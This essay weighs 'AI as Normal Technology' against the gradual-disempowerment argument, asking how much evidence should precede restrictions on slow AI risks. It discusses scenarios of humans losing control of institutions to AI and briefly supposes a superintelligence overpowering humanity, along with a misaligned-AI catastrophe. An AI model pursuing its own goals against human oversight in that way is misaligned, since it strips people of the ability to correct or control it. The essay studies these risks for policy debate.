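# How much evidence should precede action on slow AI risks: normal-technology authors and structural-risk theorists

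## What the dispute is about

Slow AI risks are harms that artificial intelligence (AI) could do to a society over years or decades, without any one accident or attack to mark their arrival. Firms might replace their staff a department at a time, and governments might hand one routine decision after another to software, until people had little say in how their society ran. Governments have reason to act early if the danger is real, but if it isn't, early action would deprive people of the benefits of a useful technology for no gain. Two groups of researchers, who both take AI seriously and think about gradual change, disagree about what anyone must show before a government restricts AI.

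### Two founding texts

The normal-technology authors take their name from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, wrote it with Sayash Kapoor. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not belittle AI. They expect AI to spread over decades, as those technologies did, because a new capability changes little until someone builds a product on it, people learn to use the product and organisations rearrange their work around it. They think this leaves time to adapt, and they see no need for drastic measures to keep people in control. In October 2026, the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show called the essay "extremely influential" when introducing Narayanan in the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

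Some readers took Narayanan and Kapoor for doubters about the technology, and the two have objected more than once. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) asked readers not to conclude from the title that they are "AI skeptics". Their forecast does not require AI models to stop improving. After the cool reception of OpenAI's GPT-5, they wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their forecast, because the delay they expect in AI's effects on society comes from people and organisations. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeated that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly while society changes at the speed of its institutions.

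One condition on the thesis has become more prominent. The 2025 guide applied the thesis even to AI systems that improve themselves. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity of that sort arrives, though he added that he was not very worried about it.

The founding text on the other side, *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, appeared in January 2025. Its title refers to humans losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the people on whom those systems depended. Jan Kulveit works at Charles University in Prague, and his five co-authors include David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto. They hold that institutions serve human interests largely because they need humans, and that the loss of influence could be "effectively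 irreversible" once that need has gone. This could happen without any machine rebelling. Later that year, the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the argument as a position paper titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

Kulveit and his colleagues are structural-risk theorists. Structural risk is danger that arises from incentives and competition among people, firms and states, rather than from a single accident, misuse or rogue system. Structural-risk theorists think these pressures could cause humanity to lose control of its institutions even if AI advances gradually. The structural perspective goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), which compared such dangers to an avalanche, where what made the slope so steep may matter more than what set off the slide. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*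 (2019) described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which institutions use machine learning to pursue whatever they can measure, such as profit or reported crime, until human intentions no longer guide them.

A 2018 crash, in which a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed someone, illustrates the structural idea. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was said to be thinking of cutting the project. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

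Narayanan and Kapoor draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same company. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber eventually had to sell it. Cruise, another aggressive competitor, lost its licence and fell behind, while the cautious Waymo took the lead. In their view, markets and regulators punished carelessness. The two accounts are compatible, since competition can cause an accident and then penalise the firm that had it. But the penalty depended on a crash that everyone could see and trace to one company. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that regulators were slow to act on social media, and that researchers still argue about what harm its recommendation algorithms have done. Slow harms from AI could well be more like the harms of social media than like car crashes.

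The dispute is not about a sudden takeover by machines, and not quite about speed, although the two groups use the word "gradual" differently. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow change. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that slow change would be enough to disempower people, so evidence that AI is spreading slowly does not refute them. Some in the structural camp also have a shorter period in mind. Christiano wrote in a comment under his own post that the last stretch in which people could still avert the outcome might look "pretty brief" to an onlooker, because he expected much faster change soon afterwards.

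### Burden of proof and standard of evidence

The debate tends to mix two questions that courts keep separate: who must prove the case, and how strong the proof must be. Suppose a shop owner accuses a former cashier of stealing. If the state prosecutes, the prosecutor must prove the theft beyond reasonable doubt. If the owner sues to recover the money, the owner must show only that the theft is more likely than not. The accusing side has to prove its case in both courts, but a judge who puts the chance of theft at 70 per cent would acquit the cashier in the criminal court and order her to repay the money in the civil one.

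The burden of proof is the duty to justify a claim or a policy. The side that bears it loses if neither side proves its case, so the choice of who bears it can decide the outcome when evidence is thin. The standard of evidence is how strong the justification must be before a court accepts a claim or a government acts on it. Lawmakers can change either one. For example, a drug company must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, whereas for many ordinary goods a regulator must show that a product is dangerous before removing it from sale.

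Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who would restrict AI, arguing that a liberal state should not limit freedom for reasons that reasonable people can reject. Placing the burden there does not determine how much evidence is needed to meet it. Someone could agree that those who favor restrictions must make the case and still hold that a moderate chance of permanent loss is enough to justify them. Someone else could put the burden on AI companies and let them meet it with a few reassuring tests.

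Vredenburgh (2025) observes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* that debates about AI and human extinction normally start by assuming that humanity survives and then ask how likely a catastrophe is. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead start by assuming that powerful AI destroys humanity and then look for ways it might not. The facts are the same in both cases, but the starting assumption determines which side the gaps in the evidence count against.

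### False alarms and missed warnings

A government that must decide before the facts are known may act against a harm that would never have come (a false alarm) or fail to act against one that does come (a missed warning). For a given body of evidence, making one error less likely tends to make the other more likely.

In an invented example, a regulator reviews 100 new uses of AI, 10 of which would eventually do grave harm, and gives each an informative but imperfect score for warning signs. If the regulator restricts only the uses with very high scores, it might miss 6 of the harmful ones and wrongly restrict 3 of the 90 harmless ones. If it lowers the threshold, it might miss only 2 harmful uses but wrongly restrict 25 harmless ones. No threshold eliminates both missed warnings and false alarms, and the best threshold depends on how much worse one error is than the other.

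Better scores could reduce both errors at once, and worse ones can increase both. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and still overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It had seemed accurate in testing, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That input gives little warning because it appears only after someone has spotted the illness. Anyone who proposes to watch for the slow effects of AI risks choosing similar indicators.

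Narayanan and Kapoor worry most that acting on a false alarm about uncontrollable AI could do lasting damage. If governments let only a few licensed companies build powerful models, the market would become more concentrated, and a flaw in one widely used model would affect everything that relied on it. Kulveit and colleagues worry most about a missed warning, because nobody may be able to correct the mistake afterwards. Each side also recognises the other's concern. Kulveit and colleagues say that limits on AI will often sacrifice something of value, so firms will look for ways round them. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund early-warning systems and to require companies to report incidents.

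### Serious harm or permanent harm

An existential risk threatens human extinction or a decline from which humanity could not recover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI might cause such an outcome. A decisive risk involves an abrupt, large-scale event. The usual example is a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, that overpowers humanity in pursuit of its own goal. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions. Each weakens society's ability to absorb the next, until a triggering event that a healthier society might have withstood causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up.

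Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Fabricated images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated close to 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. None of these troubles would have been fatal alone, but then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash and riots follow. Governments are too distrusted and too busy at home to coordinate, so regional conflicts grow into wars.

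The story is a thought experiment, so it can show that the accumulative path makes sense but not that it is likely. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has carried on, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 demonstrated when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a local shock can spread around the globe, but it does little to show that the world could not recover from one, and a catastrophe is existential only if the world cannot recover.

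Narayanan and Kapoor want attention to move from decisive catastrophes to slower harms, such as rising inequality, the erosion of social trust and democratic backsliding. They say this shift roughly matches the move from decisive to accumulative risk in Kasirzadeh's distinction. But they add that Kasirzadeh's account relies largely on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, whereas their own worry is "simply about the current path of capitalism". They also think these harms are extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential".

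Kulveit and colleagues also cite Kasirzadeh. On hostile actors, they are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than either group's reputation would suggest, because their scenario requires only ordinary self-interest. It also requires no triggering event. In their milder version, the economy keeps growing and people may even stay rich while gradually losing influence over it, with no event such as a blackout to mark when the loss began.

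The main disagreement left is whether the harms would be permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the Industrial Revolution, which brought exploitation and misery as well as wealth, but also political movements that fought back. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the worst regimes of the past depended on human beings, so people kept some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. AI could remove that dependence. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a society can wait for a fair amount of evidence, because it will still be able to repair the harm it finds. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people may have lost the power to act by the time the evidence is good.

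## Why the normal-technology authors put the burden on those who would restrict AI

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on four claims, and a reader can accept some without accepting the others. The first is that AI will probably follow the pattern of earlier technologies. The second is that a liberal state owes its citizens reasons they could accept before it limits their freedom. The third is that whoever wants the limits must therefore produce the evidence for them. The fourth is that limits on who may have powerful AI could make the world more dangerous. Only the first claim depends on AI spreading slowly, so someone who expects faster change would still need to answer the other three.

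### Continuity as the default

At the end of their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say they assume AI is similar enough to past technologies that familiar patterns, such as slow diffusion, should hold "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". Like the presumption of innocence, this assumption stands until someone rebuts it. They support it with cases such as electrification, and with their own survey of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, for example to judge criminal or insurance risk. Most of these used decades-old statistical methods.

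The presumption against restricting AI is fair only if something could overturn it. Narayanan and Kapoor named one such thing in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), co-written with some of their main opponents, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The piece defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if developers build and deploy such systems within a decade. This is a real concession, but a society that waited for strong AGI before dropping the presumption would drop it at about the time it needed to be ready.

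*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives an example of default reasoning going wrong. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about COVID-19. "Growthers" extrapolated from the spread of the virus in Wuhan. "Base-raters" reasoned that most of the world does not change quickly most of the time, so they thought the worst outcomes unlikely even if they couldn't say exactly why. Base-raters are often right, but that month they were wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that their presumption allows for specific evidence, and that the case counts were such evidence. That may be so, but the base-raters had also seen the case counts and had not thought them specific enough.

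### Reasons that citizens could accept

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in July 2024 in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, that officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public because they are using the power of the state. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby has no such duty. The explanation matters more when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall much harder on some people than on others. Their example is a limit on releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. People and companies that benefit from such models would have to give them up because of a danger that many of them do not believe in.

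Narayanan and Kapoor think the fight over California's AI safety bill in 2024 supports this point. Some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their own interests. But in the two authors' experience, many of the scholars and advocates who opposed it did so mainly because they thought the government was exceeding its authority on unconvincing grounds. This is good evidence that people care about justification, but it doesn't show whether the justification for that bill was inadequate.

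The liberal principle also settles less than it first seems to. Nearly all liberals let the state stop people from harming others, and a family living downwind of a chemical plant has not consented to the plant's risks. If AI companies are exposing everyone to a serious danger, the people exposed can make the same objection. The principle requires advocates of restriction to make their case first, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not say when rejecting their evidence becomes unreasonable.

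In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor turn the principle into a rule about evidence. They explain why they listed reasons forecasters might overestimate the chance of AI destroying humanity but did not discuss reasons for underestimating it. Advocates were using high estimates to justify restrictions, so those were the estimates that needed defending. They conclude, "The burden of evidence is thus asymmetric." They add that low estimates would need the same scrutiny if anyone used them to call for restrictions. But this rule makes a missed warning more likely, because critics who look hard only for errors that exaggerate a danger will miss errors that understate it.

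Narayanan and Kapoor demand stronger justification for some policies than for others. When the stakes are lower, as in preparing for economic disruption, they consider it "less critical" that a forecast satisfy every reasonable person. Much of what a government might do about slow risks also has lower stakes.

### How restriction could backfire

Narayanan and Kapoor use the word "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people or organisations can get powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. They worry about a flaw in one dominant model, a risk with a precedent in the 2000s, when worms spread through the world's computers because so many ran Microsoft Windows. They also expect restriction to weaken safety research, since only a few companies' employees would have full access to the best models. A country that relies on scarcity for its defence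 can lose that defence all at once if a thief leaks a model or someone finds a much cheaper way to train one, and it would have little else prepared.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that trying to build all the safety into the model can also backfire. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. It could judge better with the user's search history and other personal data, but then it would hold more private data for attackers to steal and have more access and discretion. They would rather put the main defences where the attack arrives, in spam filters, browsers and staff training.

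### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson praised the normal-technology essay as among the best writing on AI and agreed that the economy looked normal so far. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, growth was average and unemployment was under 5 per cent. The number of radiologists and their wages were rising, although their work had seemed easy to automate. Thompson then asked what would happen if the essay were wrong. An AI that writes its own code might build a better model, which would build a better one in turn, whereas cars, he wrote, changed the world but did not transform themselves into fighter jets. He cited an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a 60 per cent chance that AI will reach that point of self-improvement by 2028.

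Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Thompson in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, quoting the passage where he moves from forecast to policy. Thompson can understand a government that treats AI as normal and lets Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, or one that treats AI as abnormal and stops companies from selling products it considers too dangerous. He considers AI abnormal because AI systems develop risky abilities that even their developers did not foresee. This directly challenges the presumption of continuity, because if a technology keeps surprising its developers, earlier technologies are a poor guide to it.

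The reply concentrates on what governments would have to do, and much less on whether AI is unpredictable. Thompson had left his "extraordinary" regulations vague, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, so they supplied their own definition. An intervention is more extraordinary the more of these marks it has:

1. It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that someone anticipates but nobody has yet demonstrated. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive policy could deal with the risk.
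2. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, as when a government limits what AI companies may release in order to stop criminals from misusing it.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

More marks mean a higher bar for justification. One of their historical examples shows how a law can move along this scale. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions, so the burden fell much closer to those responsible.

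Narayanan and Kapoor say that precaution is sometimes warranted. They call US export controls on chips a "modest" intervention on which reasonable people can differ. They also think voluntary testing before a model's release could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare. But they object to relying on such measures for long. Nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly, but governments could control enriched uranium, and nobody can easily make a bomb without it. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. A government that tried to keep the most advanced models from spreading would need ever stronger powers, and would need them again for the next technology. So they ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

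Thompson could fairly respond that a few months may be worth having if the danger is grave. The three marks describe how a government intervenes, but not how bad the harm would be or whether anyone could undo it. The rule as written therefore holds two policies with the same marks to the same standard, even if one is meant to prevent a bad year for small businesses and the other a permanent loss.

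The rule also permits action on slow harms more readily than its authors' reputation suggests. Suppose a legislature feared that agencies would permanently hand decisions on welfare appeals to software, and so required a human official to decide every appeal. The law would be precautionary, but it would burden the agencies handing over the decisions, and it would have gone through the normal process. Since its only mark is that it is precautionary, it should need much less justification than a ban on releasing a model.

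Within weeks of the reply, the US government took a step that had all three. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including some of the company's own employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply in time only by disabling access for all customers, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary review system and disclaimed mandatory licensing. Lawfare recounts that the administration also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing its latest model because it feared similar cyber risks, then lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June.

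The quick reversal is some evidence against the idea that such powers only grow. But in mid-July, Rinehart's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) was still describing "an ad hoc licensing regime". The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that tighter control may concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and divert money and attention from the weak systems that make cyberattacks so dangerous.

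### Building resilience before the harm

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond to AI risks by building resilience rather than restricting AI. Resilience is the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, and it has to be built before the harm occurs. In the 2025 essay they sort the policies into four groups. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the knowledge and expertise that later defences will need, for instance by funding research and hiring technical staff into government. The third consists of direct safeguards, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They expect these three groups to help however AI develops. The fourth, which includes open model releases and more competition, helps if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system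 harder to control.

Their best evidence comes from computer security. They acknowledge in the 2026 reply that slow diffusion offers no protection there, because an attacker can use a new tool without first reorganising a company. The outcome depends on whether the tool helps attackers or defenders more. Programs that search automatically for software flaws have been "superhuman" for years, in that no person could match their scale, and anyone could download them. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, and they ended up safer. During the transition, however, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines, and Narayanan and Kapoor think government intervention might plausibly have reduced the damage.

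For biological weapons, they propose defences at the later steps that an attacker cannot skip. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders better, and governments could track dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

In both fields there is an attacker to stop and a failure that somebody notices, but a slow loss of influence over institutions involves neither. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their September 2025 guide that they should have been clearer about resilience to "more diffuse risks", but they have worked out that part of their programme in much less detail. A free press can defend against corruption. It is harder to say what would protect citizens, as a patch protects software, when a state no longer needs their labour.

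The two authors also acknowledge a practical difficulty. Resilience requires legislators to pass laws and find money, and many agencies to work together, which the US federal government does not do well. Issuing an order to one company is much easier. By May 2026 the two authors had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. If resilience does not get built, a government that follows the rest of their advice will have neither restrictions nor defences. They recognise this danger, and warn that governments which neglect resilience will end up forced into extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective.

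### Uncertainty about the cure

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development was unnecessary and "likely to increase" existential risk. A reader commenting on that essay in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter asked how anyone could know that a policy would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. The objection applies more strongly to their 2025 essay, which describes the consequences of policies, including inaction, as uncertain even in direction. Another reader pointed out that society's losses from restricting AI are also uncertain and may be enormous.

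The best reply, reconstructed here, is that people can understand one mechanism that creates risk without knowing the total risk. Experience with worms and monopolies shows how concentration creates shared weaknesses, whereas nobody has any experience of AI destroying humanity. This reply is sound, but it doesn't establish that restriction raises the risk overall. For that, one must also know how much danger restriction removes, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account nobody does. Their argument supports the claim that restriction carries familiar kinds of risk, but not that it is "likely to increase" risk overall. They would lose little by dropping the stronger claim, since the liberal principle would still place the burden on those who want restrictions.

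The AI Futures Project also doubts the claim that restriction concentrates power. It asks whether a government that wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorists quickly would prefer a few large banks or thousands of cryptocurrencies. It adds that it does not want to ban open-source AI while leaving corporate AI alone, and that rules for the biggest companies and treaties between states could reduce the concentration of power. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, again by reconstruction, that a few large banks are easy to command but can also fail together. Both points are true, and they show that the effect of restriction depends heavily on its design. For example, a licence that only three firms can afford limits competition, while a safety rule that binds only those firms has the opposite effect.

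A harder problem for the two authors comes from their own principle of robustness, under which policymakers should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Open releases fail that test because, by the authors' own account, they might make a superintelligent system harder to control. The authors still "cautiously" recommend open releases, along with more readiness to change course. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Here the presumption of continuity not only puts the burden of proof on those who would restrict AI, but also leads the authors to accept a step that cannot be undone, whatever later evidence shows.

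### The charge of inconsistency

According to the AI Futures Project, the social harms that Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously, such as entrenched discrimination and the erosion of trust, fail the tests the two authors apply to catastrophe. The project argues that nobody is sure whether AI will make people trust one another more or less, and that nobody has a precise model of the process or should need one before worrying about it. It also asks whether a state that must not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs may do so to prevent "systemic" bias, which is itself a controversial idea.

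In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer this critique point by point because they thought most of it didn't address their views, so any reply has to be reconstructed. They could say that social harms have precedents, from the Industrial Revolution to social media, which makes the risk of such harms unlikely to be zero, whereas the risk of a machine takeover might be. This argument works for inequality and discrimination, but less well for trust, where even the direction of the effect is in doubt.

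The better reply is that their strict standard applies only to policies that forbid people to build or share something. With thin evidence, anyone may still worry about trust, and may ask the government to support newspapers or require AI companies to disclose how their systems fail, because such measures limit freedom very little. On this reading, the two authors are largely consistent, since most of their remedies for social harms are mild. But they also suggest that governments consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts, and a company that doubts it has harmed either could reasonably object.

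But the same reading helps structural-risk theorists. If weak evidence justifies mild measures against the erosion of trust, it also justifies equally mild measures against gradual disempowerment, even if that danger is speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor could still demand much stronger evidence for a ban or a licensing system. Structural-risk theorists would then have to show that mild measures will not be enough, or that stricter ones will come too late if governments wait for that evidence.

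## Why structural-risk theorists say the evidence will come too late

Kulveit and colleagues base their case for acting early on an account of why institutions serve people at all.

### What keeps institutions on people's side

People influence the economy, culture and the state explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or argue in public. They also have implicit influence because institutions cannot run without them. Someone who buys a coffee relies on farmers, drivers and baristas, most of whom need not care about her. They serve her because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody needs her work. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence matters more, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever lived without it.

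In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of national output for over a century. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Even ideas need people to hold them and pass them on, so an idea that ruins its believers tends to die out with them. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud gave the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected violence and sex.

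AI could remove this need. Calculators took over arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate, and AI may eventually do both. People's explicit influence would then weaken too. Strikes would achieve little if employers could replace the strikers with software, as would boycotts by people with no income. People could still vote, but the politicians they elected might depend on AI to recommend and draft new laws and explain existing ones. Companies that had profited from replacing people could spend the money on lobbying and advertising that shifted laws and public attitudes in favour of further replacement.

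Duvenaud uses clickbait to show why obedient AI would not be enough. Viewers regret watching clickbait and its producers know what they are making, but the market would still reward it even if every producer had a perfectly obedient AI.

### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose AI does most of the work in a country. Wages shrink, so income tax brings in little, and most government revenue comes from taxes on AI profits. Previously, the government had a financial reason to pay for schools and clinics, because healthy, educated people earn more and pay more tax. Now schools are only a cost to the treasury, which gains more from data centres and power stations.

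Citizens still need money, and the obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the government for payments, whereas the government used to depend on them for taxes. They could vote against a government that treated them badly, but they could not threaten to stop working. If software had also taken over policing and much of the army, the government would not need officers or soldiers who might refuse to break up a protest. It would therefore risk less by taking away a civil liberty than it does today. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent.

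Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people without jobs might become full-time activists, because they could get richer only by persuading the state to pay their group more. A government might then restrict protest simply to keep functioning, and countries that gave their citizens a real say could fall behind countries that did not.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, endorses the overall argument but doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He alludes to Mitt Romney's remark about the 47 per cent of Americans who paid no income tax; those people could still vote. He thinks it matters more that the state needs people to do the work, and that they can refuse or rebel.

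Pensioners pose a similar problem, since most do no paid work and yet democracies treat them rather well. Kulveit and his colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that no democracy has ever had an electorate made up almost entirely of people it did not need. That is true, but it also means nobody has tested the most important step in their argument, which is that a democracy would stop treating such an electorate well.

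### Why the signs would come late

People would have reason to be pleased at almost every stage of this story. Prices would fall, services would improve, and an automated state might have less crime and petty corruption. Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in an interview that the early period would probably look very good for the average person and could last a long time. He expects the frightening phase only once the machine economy has grown so large that people must compete with it for land or energy. Until then, anyone who judged the change by incomes would conclude that it was going well.

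Mowshowitz distinguishes the eventual disaster from the earlier moment when people can no longer prevent it, which might pass unnoticed. He quotes a forecast by a commentator known as Davidad that an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty. The numbers are guesses, but on a timeline like this, a society that acts only when people are visibly suffering would act after it had already lost control for good.

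The institutions that would have to gather and respond to the evidence would be losing their human staff. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, which would leave fewer people able to check its work. Officials might need one AI system to review another's decisions. A treasury that depended on AI profits would also lose revenue by restricting AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar concern about armed forces, where small losses of control might go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority.

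Evidence of harm has to come late, but evidence that AI is replacing people could come early. Kulveit and his colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, AI's share of national output, and the complexity of legislation, which roughly indicates whether people can still understand it. A statistics office could start work on some of these measures now. But high numbers would show only that institutions need people less. Someone who doubts that this need is what keeps institutions serving people would see no cause for alarm, and might change their mind only when the harm arrived. So whether the evidence comes too late depends a good deal on what one already believes about why institutions serve people.

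### What each premise rests on

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that evidence for one step in such a chain does not support the next. In their version, AI first takes over important authority, then people lose meaningful influence, then they lose every realistic way of regaining it, and finally the loss becomes permanent. Delegation establishes at most the first step, because people may still have the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

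We can observe that economies and states run on human work, taxes and spending, and that companies use their money to bend policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. The claim that institutions treat people well *because* they need them is an inference. It fits the history of states that extended schooling and votes when they wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers, but moral ideas and political movements may explain part of that history too. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". But North Korea shows that being needed guarantees very little. It needs its people's labour, yet Duvenaud also told 80,000 Hours that North Koreans would have changed their government long ago if they had almost any say in it.

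The remaining premises are conjecture. Nobody knows whether AI will replace people in nearly all work, whether losses in one system will spread to the others faster than people can correct them, or whether the result would be permanent. The case for acting early depends most on permanence, which is also the premise with the least evidence. Kulveit and colleagues usually write "could" and "might", but they state without qualification in their summary that the disempowerment "would be global and permanent".

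### The shell game and the burden of proof

Kulveit has noticed that people tend to answer the argument by pointing to some other institution. If automation takes away wages, they say, the state will redistribute income. If the state stops needing its citizens, culture and democratic habits will restrain it. If culture drifts, there will be an economic or political remedy. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but nobody shows that any particular institution would preserve human influence. Kulveit calls the pattern a shell game because that job always seems to fall to another institution.

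This complaint is persuasive only if the institutions could fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that the market, the state and culture each have a 30 per cent chance of ceasing to protect people. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or just under 3 per cent, and pointing to the next institution is a good answer. But if each protects people only because it needs them, a single cause could make all three fail, and the chance of that could be as high as 30 per cent.

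Kulveit's argument shifts the burden of proof to anyone who expects the state or culture to keep serving people once it no longer needs them. Narayanan and Kapoor presume that institutions will adapt to AI as they adapted to earlier technologies. If institutions adapted in people's favour because they needed people, that record is a poor guide to what they will do when that need is gone.

That is a fair demand to make of a prediction, but it does not settle who must justify a policy. If someone cannot show that the welfare state would survive automation, that alone does not give the government grounds to forbid people to build or use AI. The demand also depends on the assumption that AI will make most people unnecessary, which structural-risk theorists still have to support.

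Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI might help a small group seize power, suggests a way to keep the burden from shifting. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he proposes that the state use AI taxes to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on the government's decisions each year. Kulveit replied that property rights last only as long as a state enforces them, so the state becomes "more load-bearing". Davidson answered that the state already bears the whole load. But someone who lives entirely on investments cannot earn more after losing them, as a worker who loses her savings can. Davidson's scheme would therefore protect people better from a neglectful government than from a hostile one.

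### Whether anyone was in control to begin with

Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, responded to the paper by asking when humans were ever in control. Even in a democracy, a majority that wanted to switch off one company's data centre might not succeed, because laws and courts protect the owner. Most people in history had much less say. If people have never had control, it is hard to say what they would be losing.

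Mowshowitz replies that nobody was in charge, but that human preferences, however unequally they counted, still shaped events more than anything else. When a system failed people badly enough, they could eventually replace it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset goals. Under this definition, the data centre is no objection as long as people could change the law that protects it if enough of them cared. People can also lose influence that was weak and unequal from the start.

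The definition does not yet provide a way to measure disempowerment, though. Kulveit and colleagues list as open questions how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, and at what point the loss becomes critical. Duvenaud admitted to Wiblin that the claims are "very vague", partly because one must first define what it means for a group to want something. His co-author Deger Turan and others were trying to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment on a smaller scale, in how people use language models. Legislatures have nothing to write into law until someone finds a defensible threshold.

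It is also unclear who "humanity" refers to. Davidson thinks that if AI systems do what their owners want, it is more likely that a few owners, executives and officials will end up with power than that everyone will lose it. He guesses that everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Kulveit answers that the head of a large institution often serves it more than directs it, as the history of kings suggests. For most citizens, the two outcomes would be much the same. But governments have long experience of limiting concentrated power through competition law and constitutions, so they would at least know what to look for if a few people were gaining it.

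### Whether anything could count against the argument

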